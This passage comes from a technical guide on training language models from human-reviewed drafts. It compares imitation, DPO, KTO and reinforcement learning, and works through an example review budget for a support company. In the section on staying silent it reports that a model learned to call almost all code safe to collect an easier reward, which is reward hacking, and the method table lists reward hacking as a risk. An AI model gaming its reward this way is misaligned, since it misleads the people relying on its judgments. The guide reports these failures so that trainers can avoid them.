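Choosing a method is harder when very few of the model's outputs are approved. Tajwar and colleagues found that lowering the probability of bad outputs helps most when good ones are rare. But if the model never writes a good output, there is none to imitate or to pair with a rejected one. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) faced this problem in *Aryabhata*, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for the maths section of an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model wrote four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions, and a program compared the final answers with the answer key.

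| Correct solutions out of four | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | Reinforcement learning only |
| 1 | 9,647 | Fine-tuning |
| 2 | 9,066 | Fine-tuning |
| 3 | 12,643 | Fine-tuning |
| 4 | 67,247 | Fine-tuning, on a 10% sample |

If Rastogi and colleagues had trained the model to imitate every correct solution, 80% of those solutions would have come from questions that the model always got right. Using only a 10% sample of the solutions to these questions cut the share from such questions to about 29%.

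The researchers set aside the 31,470 questions with no correct solution and used them in reinforcement learning, where the model could try many more times. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 4% with four attempts and 47% with 64. The training started with eight attempts per question and went up to 64 on hard ones. It compared each attempt with the others at the same question, so the model learned nothing from a question if every attempt failed. The researchers filtered out questions that stayed too hard, and they don't report how many of the 31,470 were left or how the model did without them.

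Removing the easiest and hardest examples from reinforcement learning can reduce a model's accuracy. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find security flaws in C and C++ code. When they removed those examples, the share of cases in which the model judged both the flawed code and its repaired version correctly fell from 18.8% to 16.0%.

A company can't ask its employees to review 64 drafts of one reply. It could have them write replies to the messages that the model always gets wrong, or it could keep the good parts of the failed replies. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in a sample of 20 runs by software agents, at most 24% of the steps in the failed runs were mistakes. In its method, another language model marks the steps worth learning from. A reviewer could similarly mark the sound paragraphs of a rejected reply.

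### When the model can stay silent

Imitation is a bad fit for tasks where the right response is sometimes to do nothing. Reviewers see only the suggestions the model makes, so every approved example contains a suggestion, and a model that imitates them learns to suggest something every time. To learn when not to make a suggestion, it needs either examples where making none was right or a reward that scores a poor suggestion lower than none, like the one Cursor uses for Tab. A separate filter is still simpler to try first.

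A reward for reporting no problem must be set carefully. Li and colleagues tried rewarding their model for naming the correct type of security flaw or correctly calling the code safe. Because naming the flaw was much harder, the model learned to call almost everything safe. They got better results by using a judge model to check whether the explanation identified the real cause.

Preference training can also make a model intervene too often. In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026), a model could revise its code for security while writing it. After DPO it made about three times as many revisions as after fine-tuning, and the code was no more secure. Whichever method a company chooses, it should track how often the model intervenes as well as how often people accept its suggestions.

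### Using one method after the other

Many of these experiments used fine-tuning first, then preference training. This order makes sense because fine-tuning makes good outputs likely, and preference training then teaches the model to favor them over slightly worse ones. *SkelDPO* (2026), which trains models to write efficient code, found that DPO did better when it started from a better fine-tuned model.

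How long to fine-tune depends on which training method follows. Li and colleagues found that more passes of fine-tuning consistently improved the results of DPO and ORPO. Ren and Sutherland saw probabilities fall faster in DPO after longer fine-tuning, but this doesn't necessarily conflict, because they measured probabilities and not the quality of the answers. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, however, a model with five passes of fine-tuning ended up 9.1% worse than one with three. Its answers varied so little that sampling several of them no longer turned up better ones. Skipping fine-tuning was also much worse.

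With these stages tuned, the share of cases judged correctly rose from 7.5% before training to 15.0% with fine-tuning, 15.1% with ORPO, 16.9% with DPO and 21.1% with GRPO. The GRPO model learned from fresh answers that a judge model scored against detailed criteria. A review gate can also supply fresh drafts, so a company that fine-tunes on approved outputs should then collect its preference pairs from the fine-tuned model.

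### A plan for 10,000 reviewed drafts

Suppose the support company has reviewed one draft for each of 10,000 messages, approving 8,000 and rejecting 2,000. It has no pairs, but it could have the model write a second draft for each message whose first draft was rejected. Reviewers would approve perhaps half of these, since those messages are probably harder than average. The 2,000 extra reviews would take about 33 hours at a minute each and produce about 1,000 pairs.

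Generating second drafts for the other 8,000 messages would be inefficient. If the same model writes both drafts and reviewers apply the same standard, a message with one approved and one rejected draft is equally likely to have them in either order. About 1,000 messages would have a rejected draft followed by an approved one, so about 1,000 would have an approved draft followed by a rejected one. Finding the latter would require reviewing 8,000 second drafts, or about eight reviews per pair, compared with two per pair when the first draft was rejected.

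| Option | Extra reviews | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the approvals | 0 | 8,000 approved drafts |
| Train on single verdicts, for example with KTO | 0 | 8,000 approved and 2,000 rejected drafts |
| Review 2,000 new messages, then imitate | 2,000 | 9,600 approved drafts |
| Review second drafts, imitate, then use DPO | 2,000 | 9,000 approved drafts and 1,000 pairs |
| Use employees' corrections of the rejected drafts | 0 | 8,000 approved drafts, 2,000 corrected ones and 2,000 pairs |

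The first option costs nothing and is a sensible baseline, but one round of imitation at 80% approval can make an output at most 1.25 times as likely. Reviewing 2,000 new messages gives the company 20% more of the same kind of data, since most of the new approvals would again be for easy messages.

KTO uses every verdict and needs no further reviews. Weighting each rejection four times as heavily as an approval balances the two groups and makes training favour drafts with better than 80% approval. But most of the rejections come from hard messages, so the model may learn to avoid whatever those messages have in common.

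The second drafts avoid this, because both sides of each pair answer the same message. They also add 1,000 approved replies to messages that are hard for the model. A thousand pairs isn't many, but the gains on patient messages in the hospital study came from only 1,300 training examples. Reviewers shouldn't know they are reading a second attempt, or they may judge it more leniently. Both drafts fail on another 1,000 messages, and an employee's own reply is most useful for those.

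Training on pairs of rejected drafts and corrected replies may give the most benefit for the effort if employees already correct drafts before sending them, because the company then has 2,000 corrected replies without extra work. The pairs also teach the model to imitate the editors' length and style. If employees rewrite the replies from scratch, those replies are better used as demonstrations.

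A reasonable order is to fine-tune on the approved and corrected replies first, then run DPO on the pairs with an imitation term added. The company should keep the second stage only if it beats the first on new messages.

To test this fairly, the company should compare copies of the model trained on data from the same number of reviews. Using 12,000 reviews each, one copy could imitate the 9,600 approved drafts and another could learn from the 9,000 approvals and 1,000 pairs. The company would then randomly assign each incoming message to one of these copies or to the current model, and reviewers would judge the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. The test needs no extra reviews, because someone has to read every draft anyway.

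About 900 messages per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% approval, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 82% would take about 6,000. Easy and hard topics are worth examining separately, since a gain on customs disputes could go unnoticed among thousands of password resets. The company should also audit a sample of each version's approved drafts.

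### Choosing a method

| Conditions | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the required format | Fine-tuning on demonstrations or edited drafts | The model copies accidental features, such as length |
| Fewer than about 1,000 examples, or a task with a strict rule | Imitation of approved drafts | Little improvement, and the model copies errors that reviewers missed |
| Good drafts with one recurring fault | Preference training on corrected pairs, with an imitation term | Likelihood displacement |
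| Many acceptable answers | Preference training that treats two approved drafts as a tie, or a higher beta | Weaker preference for the best answers |
| Very high approval | Preference training on rejections that a second reviewer has confirmed | Too few rejections, and mistakes among them |
| Very low approval, with an automatic check | Fine-tuning on the successes, then reinforcement learning with many attempts per prompt | Reward hacking, and no progress on prompts where every attempt fails |
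| Very low approval, with human reviewers | Demonstrations, or the sound parts of rejected drafts | The cost of employees' time |
| Silence is an option | A filter, or reinforcement learning with a reward for silence | A model that speaks too often or hardly ever |
| Thousands of approvals and a fair number of rejections | Imitation, then DPO on pairs from second drafts | Stronger amplification of reviewers' mistakes |
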